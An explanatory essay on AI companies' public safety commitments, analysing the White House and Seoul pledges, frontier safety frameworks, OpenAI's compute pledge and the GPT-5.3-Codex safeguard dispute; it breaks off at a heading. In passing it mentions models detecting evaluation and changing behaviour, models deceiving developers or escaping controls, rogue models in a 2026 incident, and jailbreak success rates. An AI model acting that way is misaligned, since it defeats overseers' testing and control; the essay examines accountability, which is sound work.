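# AI companies' public safety commitments: broken promises, unexplained gaps and claims of credit

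## What do AI companies promise about safety, and what counts as a promise?

AI companies' public safety commitments are statements in which developers of large AI models promise to take some action or accept some limit, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities before release or withholding it if it proves too dangerous. Nearly all of them began as voluntary. Companies make them in agreements with governments, in their own policy documents and, less formally, in blog posts and interviews. Outsiders rely on them because laws on the same subjects are few and recent. People often disagree about what a company promised, and sometimes about whether it promised anything.

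A dispute over Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, is a typical case. According to *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a forum post about one of the company's releases, chief executive Dario Amodei gave the investor Dustin Moskovitz the impression that Anthropic had committed "to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch", that is, not to release a model clearly better than anything already on the market. Anthropic claimed "new industry benchmarks across a wide range of cognitive tasks" when it launched Claude 3 in 2024, and a commenter under the post *Anthropic AI made the right call* compared this claim with Moskovitz's impression. But *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* also says that Anthropic never made a hard public commitment, and one Anthropic employee wrote during the argument that they had never understood the company's strategy that way, even before joining. Nobody outside the conversation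 knows exactly what Amodei told Moskovitz.

Arguments like this one mix up three complaints. A *broken commitment* is one whose terms, on every fair reading, the company did not meet when they were due. An *unexplained non-commitment* is a safety step that outsiders expect of a company, or believe it promised, but that the company has not promised, or no longer promises, without saying why. *Credit-taking* is a company's public claim that some safety work, restraint or disclosure reflects well on it. To show that a company broke a commitment, a critic needs a text and a due date. For an unexplained non-commitment, there is often no text. Credit-taking may be fair, since the work may be real and useful, but it becomes a problem when the company claims more than the work supports.

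### Where companies make their promises

On 21 July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) gave the Biden administration a set of voluntary commitments, as Ee and O'Brien (2023), in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, recount. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight. The companies agreed to:

- have insiders and outside experts attack their models in search of dangerous behaviour, a practice known as red-teaming;
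- share information about risks with one another and with governments;
- guard unreleased model weights, the numerical parameters that amount to the model itself;
- reward outsiders who report flaws;
- develop ways for users to recognise AI-generated audio and video;
- publish reports on what their models can and cannot do;
- prioritise research on societal risks such as bias and loss of privacy;
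- build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

It would be hard to show that a company had broken the last of these. The promise to publish reports is much firmer. It covers every significant new public release within scope, and the reports should include the safety evaluations, the model's important limitations and the results of adversarial testing. This promise is the basis for the system card, a document that a company publishes with a model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards.

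Where the July text refers to particular models, it covers only those more powerful overall than the industry frontier (models such as GPT-4 and Claude 2). Companies that joined later agreed to a September version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), which covers any model more powerful than the company's own current best. The September text could therefore cover a model that trailed the whole industry, which the July text would exclude. In both versions, the companies "intend" the commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues come into force.

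The administration brokered the deal, and the companies republished it as their own. OpenAI, for example, printed the full list in *Moving AI governance forward*. The deal gave nobody the job of enforcing it. The Associated Press report carried in PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) noted that some of the commitments called for third-party oversight without specifying who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account. Ee and O'Brien found that the text also has no rule for how red-teaming results should affect the decision to release a model, or for when to let the public download a model's weights. Academics have since tried to audit the companies from outside. Wang, Huang and colleagues scored them on their publicly disclosed behaviour in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*

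The Frontier AI Safety Commitments followed at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists sixteen signatories: the seven companies that had made the first White House commitments, plus Cohere, IBM, xAI, France's Mistral AI, South Korea's Naver and Samsung Electronics, the UAE's G42 and Technology Innovation Institute, and China's Zhipu.ai. Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai joined in February 2025 (MLex, 2025).

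The Seoul commitments were more specific than the White House ones. According to the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the signatories promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, in France in early 2025. Each framework was to set thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable unless the company reduced it, and to explain how the company would stay below them. "In the extreme", a company would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below the thresholds. The signatories also acknowledged that their approaches might change, and promised to publish any changes and the reasons for them.

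The British and South Korean governments announced these commitments but took no power to enforce them. Each company is accountable for its own adherence through its internal governance. It must also explain "how, if at all" outsiders help check that adherence, so a company could apparently comply by saying that they don't. Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who led the international scientific report on advanced AI, welcomed the agreement in the UK government release but added that it would "obviously" need other regulatory measures alongside it.

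Frontier safety frameworks are the documents that the Seoul signatories promised to write, though the earliest predate Seoul. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve by December 2025, including OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Each company writes its own framework, addresses it to the public, and decides when to revise it. For about the first two years, only the company could enforce its framework. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish a framework and comply with it.

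Companies also write system cards for users, researchers and journalists. These mostly report tests already done, so they are more useful for checking earlier promises than for finding new ones. Blog posts reach customers and the general public, and range from formal safety determinations to marketing.

Testimony is a company's answer to lawmakers. Knowingly making false statements to the US Congress can be a crime, but an executive who sincerely describes an intention and later drops it has not lied. Interviews carry the least formal weight, though executives' remarks in them can still be used in lawsuits. In November 2026 several non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI to block their development of AI models. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* reports that the plaintiffs cited past remarks by executives, including Amodei's,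 who suggested in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of AI development leading to disastrous outcomes. The companies did not immediately respond to the outlet's request for comment. The plaintiffs are using such remarks to show what executives knew, not to enforce a promise.

### Commitments and the statements that resemble them

A useful way to sort these statements is by what would count as the company failing to keep them. For a commitment, this is fairly definite. In its first RSP, Anthropic wrote that it would "commit to define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3", as quoted in the newsletter Obsolete. (ASL stands for AI Safety Level, Anthropic's scale of increasingly dangerous models and the protections they need.) The sentence has an actor, an act and a deadline, so an outsider can look up whether the definition existed by the deadline.

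A goal is something a company wants to achieve but has not promised to achieve. A statement can be a goal even if it uses the word "committed". When the Seoul commitments came out, Anna Makanju of OpenAI said in the UK government release that the company remained committed to working with others "to ensure AI is safe and benefits all of humanity". That statement doesn't specify any action that OpenAI could be shown to have failed to take. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public account of how it wants its models to behave, is a more detailed goal. When OpenAI updated the Model Spec in October 2026, it said that its current models do not yet fully reflect it, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

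A plan is what a company currently intends to do, and the company can change it without breaking its word. For example, OpenAI wrote in 2023 that it would "continue to invest in research" on techniques for assessing dangerous capabilities, among other things, but gave no amount or date. Companies often don't distinguish their plans from binding commitments. AI Lab Watch, a site that tracks their safety practices, advises them to make this distinction and to explain their plans for various situations.

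Forecasts are claims about what will happen. For example, Tom Lue of Google DeepMind said that the Seoul commitments "will help establish important best practices on frontier AI safety". If they do not, his forecast was wrong, but Google has not broken a promise.

Finally, some statements describe present practice. In the same press release, Michael Sellitto of Anthropic said "we have made it a priority to implement rigorous policies". That could be true or false on the day he said it, but it does not bind the company for the following year. Sellitto began the sentence with "As a safety-focused organization", so he was also claiming a little credit for the company. Many corporate statements likewise describe a practice and claim credit at the same time.

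Grammar is an unreliable guide to whether a statement is a promise. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework states, in a passage that METR quotes, "We do not deploy models that reach a High capability threshold" until the risks are sufficiently minimised. Read alone, this describes a habit, but most readers would take it as a rule because the document's purpose is to set out what OpenAI will do with dangerous models.

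### How a framework's conditional promise works

That rule is conditional, like most of the central promises in these frameworks. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* describes the general pattern, in which a company assesses the risks, sets thresholds in advance, commits to specific mitigations at each threshold, and is prepared to pause development or deployment if those mitigations are not in place.

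To assess the risk of biological weapons, for example, a company first tests its model and then compares the results with a capability threshold. METR reports that Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet by running trials of how much it helped novices, checking how far it could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen, and measuring its accuracy on a public set of biology questions. In the version of the RSP that METR examined, one of Anthropic's thresholds is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then deploy a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology is similar but has an explicit baseline. A model reaches it if it gives a novice meaningful help beyond what the tools available in 2021 could provide.

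If the model crosses the threshold, the company must apply safeguards, mainly measures to stop people misusing the deployed model and security to prevent theft of its weights. The last part is a rule for what the company does if a safeguard is missing. Under OpenAI's framework, the company does not deploy a model at the "High" level until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. At the next level, "Critical", OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. Meta's framework requires the company to stop development if a model reaches the critical threshold and Meta cannot mitigate the risk.

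Frameworks differ in which parts they include. Of the twelve that METR compared, nine contained capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting deployment and eight had conditions for halting development. Their wording differs too. Amazon says its development team "will apply appropriate safeguards" once a model crosses a threshold, while xAI lists thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize".

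OpenAI followed this sequence with its Astra model. It first judged that Astra might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity, then ran more evaluations, and on 1 September 2026 announced in *Path to Astra* that the model met the threshold. OpenAI said that Astra, given suitable tools and access, could find previously unknown security holes and work out how to exploit them, even on many well-defended systems, without a human directing each step. Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at that level, which requires stronger safeguards. Two weeks earlier, Constantin (2026) had reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, the rulebook it applied to Astra, and that its new monitoring, one of the safeguards, had a compute overhead of about 20%.

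A company can keep a conditional promise for years without pausing anything, because no model crosses the threshold or because the safeguards are ready in time. Outsiders can therefore infer very little from the absence of a pause. The promise can also fail if the company tests too late or too gently, decides that a model falls just short of the threshold, settles for weak safeguards, or amends the rule. The forum post *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)* makes a related complaint about the Seoul text, that the crucial questions about a framework are where the company sets its thresholds and whether its mitigations suffice, and that these are also the hardest to evaluate or to write a commitment about. The post suggests that a company could publish a basically meaningless framework and people might not notice.

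### Who relies on these statements, and what they cannot see

Governments rely on these commitments because they have little else to rely on. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) treats voluntary commitments as the mechanism that in practice governs the most capable AI systems. Customers need the published reports to judge what a model is fit for, which is the reason the White House text gives for publishing them. Prospective employees read a company's policies to decide whether to work there, and investors, apparently including Moskovitz, form a view of how a company will behave with their money.

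Rival companies also have a stake in these promises, because some precautions are expensive for one company to take alone and do little good unless the others follow. For these cases, AI Lab Watch recommends that a company promise to act if it gets assurance that all the other leading developers will do the same, and say what would count as assurance. Such promises work only if the companies can believe each other.

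All these people see the promise, the product and whatever else the company chooses to publish. They do not normally see the raw test results, the discussion in which managers decided that a model fell below a threshold, the state of the company's security, or the models it uses internally and has not released. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that much of the testing was still taking place inside the companies in November 2026. The commitments allow some of this secrecy. Seoul signatories may withhold information if releasing it would increase risk, or would reveal sensitive commercial details to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit, and they make that judgement themselves in the first instance. There are decent reasons for the exception, since a full account of how a model helps with a pathogen would itself be dangerous,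 but outsiders still have to take the company's word.

Rost, drawing on the political scientist Mark Bovens, lists three conditions for holding anyone to account: outsiders can observe the conduct, a competent body can demand a justification, and that body can impose consequences. The White House and Seoul texts partly meet the first condition, but neither gives any body the power to demand a justification or impose consequences. More disclosure would help, but perhaps not enough. Recent models can detect when someone is evaluating them and adjust their behaviour, so even the company's own testers may not know whether a model has crossed a threshold.

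## How should an ambiguous commitment be read?

A critic and a company can agree on every fact and still disagree about whether the company kept its promise, because they read the promise differently. It helps to work out what the promise could mean before looking at what the company did, since otherwise each side tends to pick the reading that suits it.

Start by taking the sentence apart:

1. Whom does it bind?
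2. What do they have to do?
3. What triggers the duty, and who decides that the trigger has occurred?
4. How well do they have to do it?
5. By when?
6. With what exceptions?
7. What evidence would show an outsider that they had done it?

In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI says it will review and potentially update the document at least once a year. This commitment is easy to interpret. It requires OpenAI to carry out a review, with no exceptions, and since this version dates from 15 April 2025, the first review was due by April 2026. But a review that changed nothing might leave no public trace, so an outsider could not tell whether it had taken place.

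The next step is to write out the strict and lenient readings, which are the most and least demanding interpretations that the words fairly allow. A fair reading has to fit the whole document as the company published it, and making some of the words pointless counts against a reading. A company's later explanation is evidence of what it meant, but people relied on the text in the meantime. An explanation that first appears when the company needs it should carry less weight than one it published earlier.

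Then compare both readings with what happened. There are four possible verdicts:

- **Kept:** the company did what even the strict reading asks.
- **Broken:** the promise fell due and the company failed even the lenient reading.
- **Dependent on the reading:** the company met the lenient reading but not the strict one.
- **Impossible to check:** the public evidence does not show which of the other three is right.

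A critic whose verdict is "dependent on the reading" can still say which reading is better, as long as they make clear that this is their opinion.

### The 20% compute pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced the team and said the company was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". (Compute is computing power, mostly from the specialised chips that train and run AI models.) Further down the post, OpenAI described the commitment a little differently, saying the 20% would go to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment" over the next four years. OpenAI called the new team its "chief basic research bet" but expected many teams to contribute.

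Most of the seven questions are easy to answer for this promise. It binds OpenAI, has no trigger or exceptions, and runs until July 2027. But the amount is ambiguous. If "compute" means chips, the promise covers a fifth of their output in each of the four years. If it means a stock of computing that OpenAI had bought, the company could use a fifth of that stock once, at whatever pace it chose.

Suppose, for illustration, that OpenAI's July 2023 fleet of chips could do 100 units of computing a year, and that the capacity of its whole fleet then tripled every year.

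| What the 20% means | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 units in total, spread evenly | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| 20 units in total, mostly at the end | 2 | 2 | 2 | 14 | 20 |
| 20% of the July 2023 fleet every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| 20% of the whole growing fleet | 20 | 60 | 180 | 540 | 800 |

The largest total is 40 times the smallest. The reading behind it isn't fair, because it ignores the words "secured to date", but it is easy to see how people arrived at it. The South China Morning Post left out "to date" when it covered the launch. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, tweeted that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). A year later, five US senators asked in a letter published by Senator Brian Schatz's office (2024) whether OpenAI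 would honour its commitment to dedicate 20% "of its computing resources" to AI safety research. Anyone who expected the largest total would have been surprised by the smallest, which in the example is 20 units, or half a percent of all the computing that OpenAI's chips could do over the four years.

The purpose is ambiguous too, though less so. "This effort" comes right after the mention of the new team, so a reader could reasonably take the compute to be for that team. Under the later passage, any team's work on superintelligence alignment could count. Neither passage obviously covers ordinary product safety, and OpenAI wrote in the same post that the team's work was in addition to its existing work on making current models like ChatGPT safer.

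The strict reading is 20 units a year for the Superalignment team. The lenient reading is a total of 20 units by July 2027, on any schedule, for any team's work on superintelligence alignment.

OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, less than a year after announcing it. For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) spoke to about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who all said it never received close to 20% of the compute secured as of July 2023. The team got far less in the company's quarterly budgets, and leadership routinely turned down its requests for more between budgets. One source said the team never learned how to calculate the 20%, which could have meant 20% each year, 5% each year, or 1% or 2% for three years and then the bulk in the fourth.

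These sources were anonymous, and some feared losing their jobs or equity. But they agreed on the central point, and Kahn reports disagreement only about when and why the problems began. Leike also said publicly after resigning that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". According to Tech Brew, the New Yorker reported in 2026 that the team's share was around 1–2%, on the oldest hardware. Measured against the July 2023 fleet, that would fall well short of an even 5% a year. It would still fit a schedule that left most of the compute until the end, although the Superalignment team no longer existed by then.

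OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment, but its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied to the senators. He wrote that the company would keep its promise to allocate 20% of its computing resources to safety-related research over multiple years, as BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported, and that the commitment had always been for safety work across the company rather than for one team. On 1 August 2024, chief executive Sam Altman similarly wrote of "at least 20% of the computing resources" for "safety efforts across the entire company", in a post reproduced in Engadget's *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access*.

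Kwon's answer and Kahn's reporting can both be true, since OpenAI could have left this team short of compute while using it for safety work elsewhere. But "safety efforts" is a much wider category than superintelligence alignment, and a company could meet much of such a commitment with work it was already doing. Altman later told the New Yorker that OpenAI would still "run safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects", which suggests that the category could include work only loosely related to safety.

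The verdict is *impossible to check*. If Kahn's sources are right, OpenAI broke the commitment on the strict reading. On the lenient reading, it has until July 2027, and even then outsiders would need OpenAI's own figures, with superintelligence alignment counted separately from other safety work. Outsiders can already say that OpenAI refused the team's requests for compute while the team was far below 20%. At best, the company was leaving nearly all of the promised compute to be used later and by other people.

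### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

The next case depends on how two columns of a table fit together. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and treated it as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the first of its models to get that rating. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, then accused OpenAI of skipping a safeguard that the framework required, which OpenAI denied (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

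OpenAI's table of capability thresholds lists the risks of each level in one column and the required safeguards in the next. For High cyber capability, the required safeguards include protection against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment", with no further condition. Misalignment here means a model working against its developers' intentions, for example by deceiving them or getting round the controls on it. In the risk column, OpenAI says that models able to bypass its controls could compromise its ability to manage every other risk, but it introduces this danger with the words "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". OpenAI defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out a long sequence of actions, enough for something like a serious cyberattack, without human direction.

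The strict reading requires misalignment safeguards for any model with a High cyber rating, while the lenient reading requires them only if the model also has long-range autonomy. OpenAI took the lenient view in a note in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), published on the day of the release. The company said it had "recently realized" that its wording was ambiguous and could suggest that any High cyber model needed the safeguards, and it promised to make its intended meaning more explicit in future versions.

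OpenAI's reading is defensible because the safeguards in the table seem to address the risks listed beside them. Misuse safeguards protect against human attackers, while misalignment safeguards protect against a model that escapes its controls, a risk OpenAI describes only for autonomous models. The entry for High biological capability doesn't mention that risk or require misalignment safeguards.

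The other reading can be supported from an appendix, where OpenAI lists claims it could use to show that it had dealt with misalignment risk. The first is that the model lacks the ability to act autonomously, a claim that would have little use if the requirement never applied to models without that ability. The safeguards column, where OpenAI states what it requires, also contains no autonomy condition. Nor does this reading rest only on hindsight. An earlier forum post about the 2025 version, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, said that High cyber capability "probably" triggers misalignment safeguards.

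 The doubt was there before anyone had a model to defend.

The appendix also makes the two readings more similar than the dispute suggests. Both depend on whether the model can act alone over long periods, but they differ on what happens when nobody knows. The strict reading requires OpenAI to show that the model can't do this, while the lenient reading lets the safeguards wait until there is evidence that it can.

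In February 2026, OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had no robust evaluations for long-range autonomy and had to rely on proxies. It took the opposite approach to the cyber rating, applying the High rating as a precaution because it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that threshold but could not rule it out.

The evidence on autonomy was mixed. The model completed 80% of OpenAI's simulated network attacks, against 53% for its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, and OpenAI said the results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model kept making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours of analysis. But when the security company Irregular tested it on planning and executing multi-stage cyber scenarios, it solved none of them. OpenAI's spokesperson told Nolan that the model "did not demonstrate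 long-range autonomy capabilities", citing the proxy tests and the judgement of internal experts. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not prove this, because an earlier and less advanced model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

If the lenient reading is right and OpenAI's judgement about autonomy was sound, the safeguards were not yet due and the company kept its promise. On the strict reading, they were due, and OpenAI does not appear to have kept its promise. It was monitoring its staff's use of Codex, but only after the fact, and it wrote that this monitoring would not be adequate for the report the framework requires on misalignment safeguards. OpenAI argued that the requirement did not apply, and did not claim in the system card to have met it in some other way.

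The verdict is therefore *dependent on the reading*. I think the text somewhat favors the strict reading, but the risk column keeps the lenient one plausible. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the criteria did not look ambiguous to him. If he is right, the verdict should be "broken".

In November 2025, OpenAI said in the system card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that it expected models to cross the High cyber threshold "in the near future". It then had about three months to reread the threshold's requirements and fix the wording, which is roughly what the Midas Project says it should have done. In the company's favour, it disclosed the ambiguity itself, in the document that came with the model.

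The dispute over wording had legal stakes because SB 53 had by then made it a legal duty to comply with a published framework. OpenAI told Nolan it was confident in its compliance, and the California Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. In July 2026, after an incident involving rogue OpenAI models, Fortune (2026) reported that some experts were again questioning whether the company had properly implemented the same safeguard.

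### Where the ambiguity comes from

Undefined terms are the most common source of ambiguity. The White House commitments require reports on "significant" public releases without defining the term. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does not specify how many employees have to use a model before its internal deployment is "large-scale". The framework's most important undefined term is probably "sufficiently minimize", the standard in its rule on deploying High models.

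OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) claimed "stronger requirements" for what that phrase means in practice. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* found the new version clearly better than the old, but complained that the sections on safeguards said almost nothing about how sure OpenAI had to be that they worked, and concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

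The release of GPT-5.3-Codex shows how much room for interpretation the phrase leaves. OpenAI hired testers to look for universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards on many different requests. They found six complete ones in 1,375 hours of attacks on one layer of the defences. The UK's AI Security Institute developed another in about ten hours. Given up to 200 attempts, that jailbreak succeeded on about 78% of a set of prohibited cyber requests. OpenAI still judged the risk sufficiently minimised, mainly because it expected such jailbreaks to be hard to find, but also because it expected its account monitoring to catch people who used them. That judgement may have been sensible, but the framework doesn't set a level of protection that an outsider could compare it with.

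Missing dates and schedules create a different problem, because critics can't tell when a company is late. OpenAI promised to clarify its autonomy wording in "future versions" of the framework but didn't say when the next version would appear. Its compute pledge has an end date but no schedule, so OpenAI could have provided almost none of the compute by the third year without being late.

Verbs such as "may", "could" and "expect to" often make an apparent duty optional. OpenAI says that it "may seek" outside stress tests of its safeguards, particularly for models above the High threshold, and that its Safety Advisory Group, the internal committee that oversees the framework, "may opt" to get independent expert opinions. It would still be keeping to this wording if it never did either. OpenAI also lists dozens of measures in the appendix on safeguards, but warns readers not to take them as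 a definitive list of what it will do.

Some commitments also depend on triggers that the company judges for itself. OpenAI will work with outside evaluators if it deems that a deployment "warrants deeper testing", and only "when available and feasible". If it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, the Safety Advisory Group decides. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members and can make decisions without the group. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision on deployment and can accept any remaining risk, although the board can reverse that decision.

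Coggins, Daniell and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, sorted what the document demands from what it merely encourages or allows. The claim in their title is mostly fair. Although OpenAI writes that High models "are required to have" robust and effective safeguards, its own leadership decides whether a model is High and whether the safeguards are good enough, so the text guarantees very little by itself.

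### Honest uncertainty and open exits

Companies can reasonably defend some of this vagueness because the technology changes quickly and a precise promise can become outdated. In July 2025 OpenAI revised one of its sets of hacking challenges, partly to remove tasks that had become trivial or failed to test meaningful abilities. If it had promised in 2023 to act when a model reached a certain score on the old set, that score might soon have stopped measuring anything useful. OpenAI also says that many of the safeguards it describes need further research. A company required to give exact numbers anyway might choose ones it was sure to meet.

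The objection to vague commitments is that the company gets to decide what they mean, usually when it has something to lose. In both of these cases, OpenAI chose an interpretation that required less of it than its critics expected. This can happen without anyone planning it, because someone can write a loose sentence in good faith and a colleague with a launch date can choose the less demanding reading two years later.

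Ambiguity is easier to excuse when the company could not have been more precise. Nobody in February 2026 had a robust test for long-range autonomy, so OpenAI could not have written an exact threshold for it. But OpenAI knew its own intentions, and could have added a clause to the table saying whether the safeguards required one condition or two. The ambiguity in the compute pledge is even harder to excuse. OpenAI could have said in July 2023 whether 20% meant every year or in total, because the answer didn't depend on how AI would develop.

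A company can also admit uncertainty and still bind itself by saying what it will do until it knows more. When OpenAI published its framework in 2025, it had not worked out what safeguards a Critical model would need, but it wrote that it would halt further development of such a model until it had specified them. OpenAI also reserves the right to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without them. It may do so only if it acknowledges the change publicly, stays more protective than the rival, and judges that the overall risk does not meaningfully increase. That exception still leaves a lot to OpenAI's judgement, but relaxing the safeguards without telling the public would break the commitment.

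How a company responds when someone points out an ambiguity is further evidence, and OpenAI's record is uneven. OpenAI itself raised the problem with the autonomy wording and said which meaning it intended, though that meaning was convenient for the company. Five senators asked OpenAI a direct question about the compute pledge, but when Altman publicly restated the pledge the next week, he still did not say what the 20% was a share of.

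## Is a company answerable for a promise others believe it made?

In the disputes over compute and GPT-5.3-Codex, both sides could argue about statements OpenAI had made. Sometimes, though, people are sure that a company made a promise, but nobody can produce the words. Two such disputes began in the spring of 2024. One was about whether AI companies had agreed to let the British government test their models before release, and the other was about whether Anthropic had promised not to advance the frontier of AI capabilities.

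A critic in such a dispute could be accusing the company of breaking a promise, or of knowingly letting people believe in a promise it never made. The second can be shabby, especially when the company gains from the false belief, but it isn't the same as breaking a promise.

### What the companies agreed to at Bletchley Park

In his *PM London Tech Week speech* (June 2023), Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had "committed to give early or priority access to models" for research and safety purposes. Because of the "or", a company could arguably keep that promise by giving officials priority access to a model already on sale.

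Sunak then hosted the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. On the second day, governments and companies issued a joint statement, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). It names ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, if Google and Google DeepMind are counted separately. The companies and governments "recognised the importance" of collaborating on testing the next generation of models. They acknowledged that tests should take place before and after release, and that developers have a responsibility to test for safety.

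No company promises in this text to give anyone a model before release. The governments recognise a growing role in ensuring that outsiders test models "developed within their countries". For a model built in California, that suggests a larger role for the American government than for the British one, although the statement adds that governments keep their responsibilities wherever a model is deployed.

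Sunak described a firmer agreement the same day. In his *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), he announced a "landmark agreement" under which governments and companies would "work together on testing the safety of new AI models before they are released". He also welcomed the companies' agreement to "deepen the privileged access" that the UK had to their models. UKTN's *Companies agree to test safety of AI models before release, says Sunak* (2023) noted that it was unclear whether the agreement was voluntary or binding. The UK government's press release for the event, *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing* (2023), includes statements from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Both welcomed Britain's new AI Safety Institute, which would do the testing, and Amodei looked forward to "partnering closely", but neither mentioned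 giving it access to models before release.

Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative for the summit, went further six days later, in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). He told MPs that all nine companies (he evidently counted Google once) had agreed to work with governments on testing their next models for the most extreme risks before release. When the MP Dawn Butler asked whether the developers had agreed to provide full access, he said she would see in the summit statement "that they agree to provide access consistent with pre-deployment testing". The published statement has no such sentence. Clifford also said that the agreement was non-binding, that the companies could in theory "renege and walk away from it tomorrow", and that officials were still negotiating detailed access agreements with three leading labs.

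The next day, in UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the science department told MPs that Britain had "welcomed commitments from companies in attendance" to allow testing before deployment. Outsiders repeated the claim as fact, including the Ada Lovelace Institute, whose *Safety first?* said that Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic had committed before the summit to provide pre-release access. By then three lists of companies were in circulation: Sunak's three, Clifford's nine and the institute's four. The lists may differ because there were several private agreements, but they could also differ because people were passing on a belief instead of reading a document.

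### The Politico report and the replies

In April 2024 Politico reported, citing four people close to the matter, that OpenAI and Meta were about to release new models without having given the UK institute access. Anthropic had not let the institute test its models before release either, and had launched Claude 3 in March. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, wrote in its newsletter that all three had "failed to share their models" before deployment, and that only Google DeepMind had given access. It took this as a strong signal that the public shouldn't trust AI companies to keep safety commitments that conflict with their business interests. Its accusation against OpenAI and Meta was stronger than Politico's report, which described models that the two companies had not yet released and could still have shared.

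Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that testing before deployment was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". He also said, in a remark the newsletter left out, that Anthropic was working with the institute on how to do it. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that companies could not be "jumping through hoops" in every jurisdiction and that Meta's main relationship was with the American institute. Sources at other labs worried about leaked intellectual property and delayed releases. In these replies, neither Clark nor Clegg denied that his company had made a promise.

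In May the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee called on the next government to name any developers that had refused access "in contravention of the agreement" at Bletchley, and to report their reasons. The MPs were more careful about whether any had refused, writing in a passage of their report quoted by Computer Weekly that the suggestions of refused access, "if true", would undermine the institute's mission.

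People who looked for the agreement found only the summit statement. One commenter under the Center for AI Safety newsletter called it "devoid of specific commitments", and another suspected that the story had been distorted in the retelling. A third thought it odd that none of the labs had said so when Politico asked. Someone elsewhere online claimed that Politico was wrong, having heard privately from people at the institute and at either OpenAI or Anthropic that DeepMind was not the only company sharing models before release. This is hearsay, and the person gave no further detail because information about unreleased models is secret.

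Anthropic did give the institute access to a later model. The forum post *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* infers from Anthropic's silence on the details that this was "maximally shallow access". DeepMind, by contrast, had let outside testers turn its safety filters down or off. Shallow access might still have satisfied the British government, at least at first, because Clifford had told MPs that officials needed, at a minimum, to test the version of a model that the public would get.

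The British government could clear up some of this but has chosen not to. In January 2026 an MP asked which companies had given the institute access to their latest models before release. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied for the government that, for commercial and security reasons, it "does not give a running commentary" on the models it can test.

Going by the published text, the companies did not break a commitment, because the text contains no request for access. It is impossible to check whether they broke a spoken or private one. The repeated claims by Sunak, Clifford and the science department are reasonable evidence that company representatives said something encouraging in private. But all three also had a summit to present as a success, and none of them published what the companies said.

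### Who has to correct a mistaken belief?

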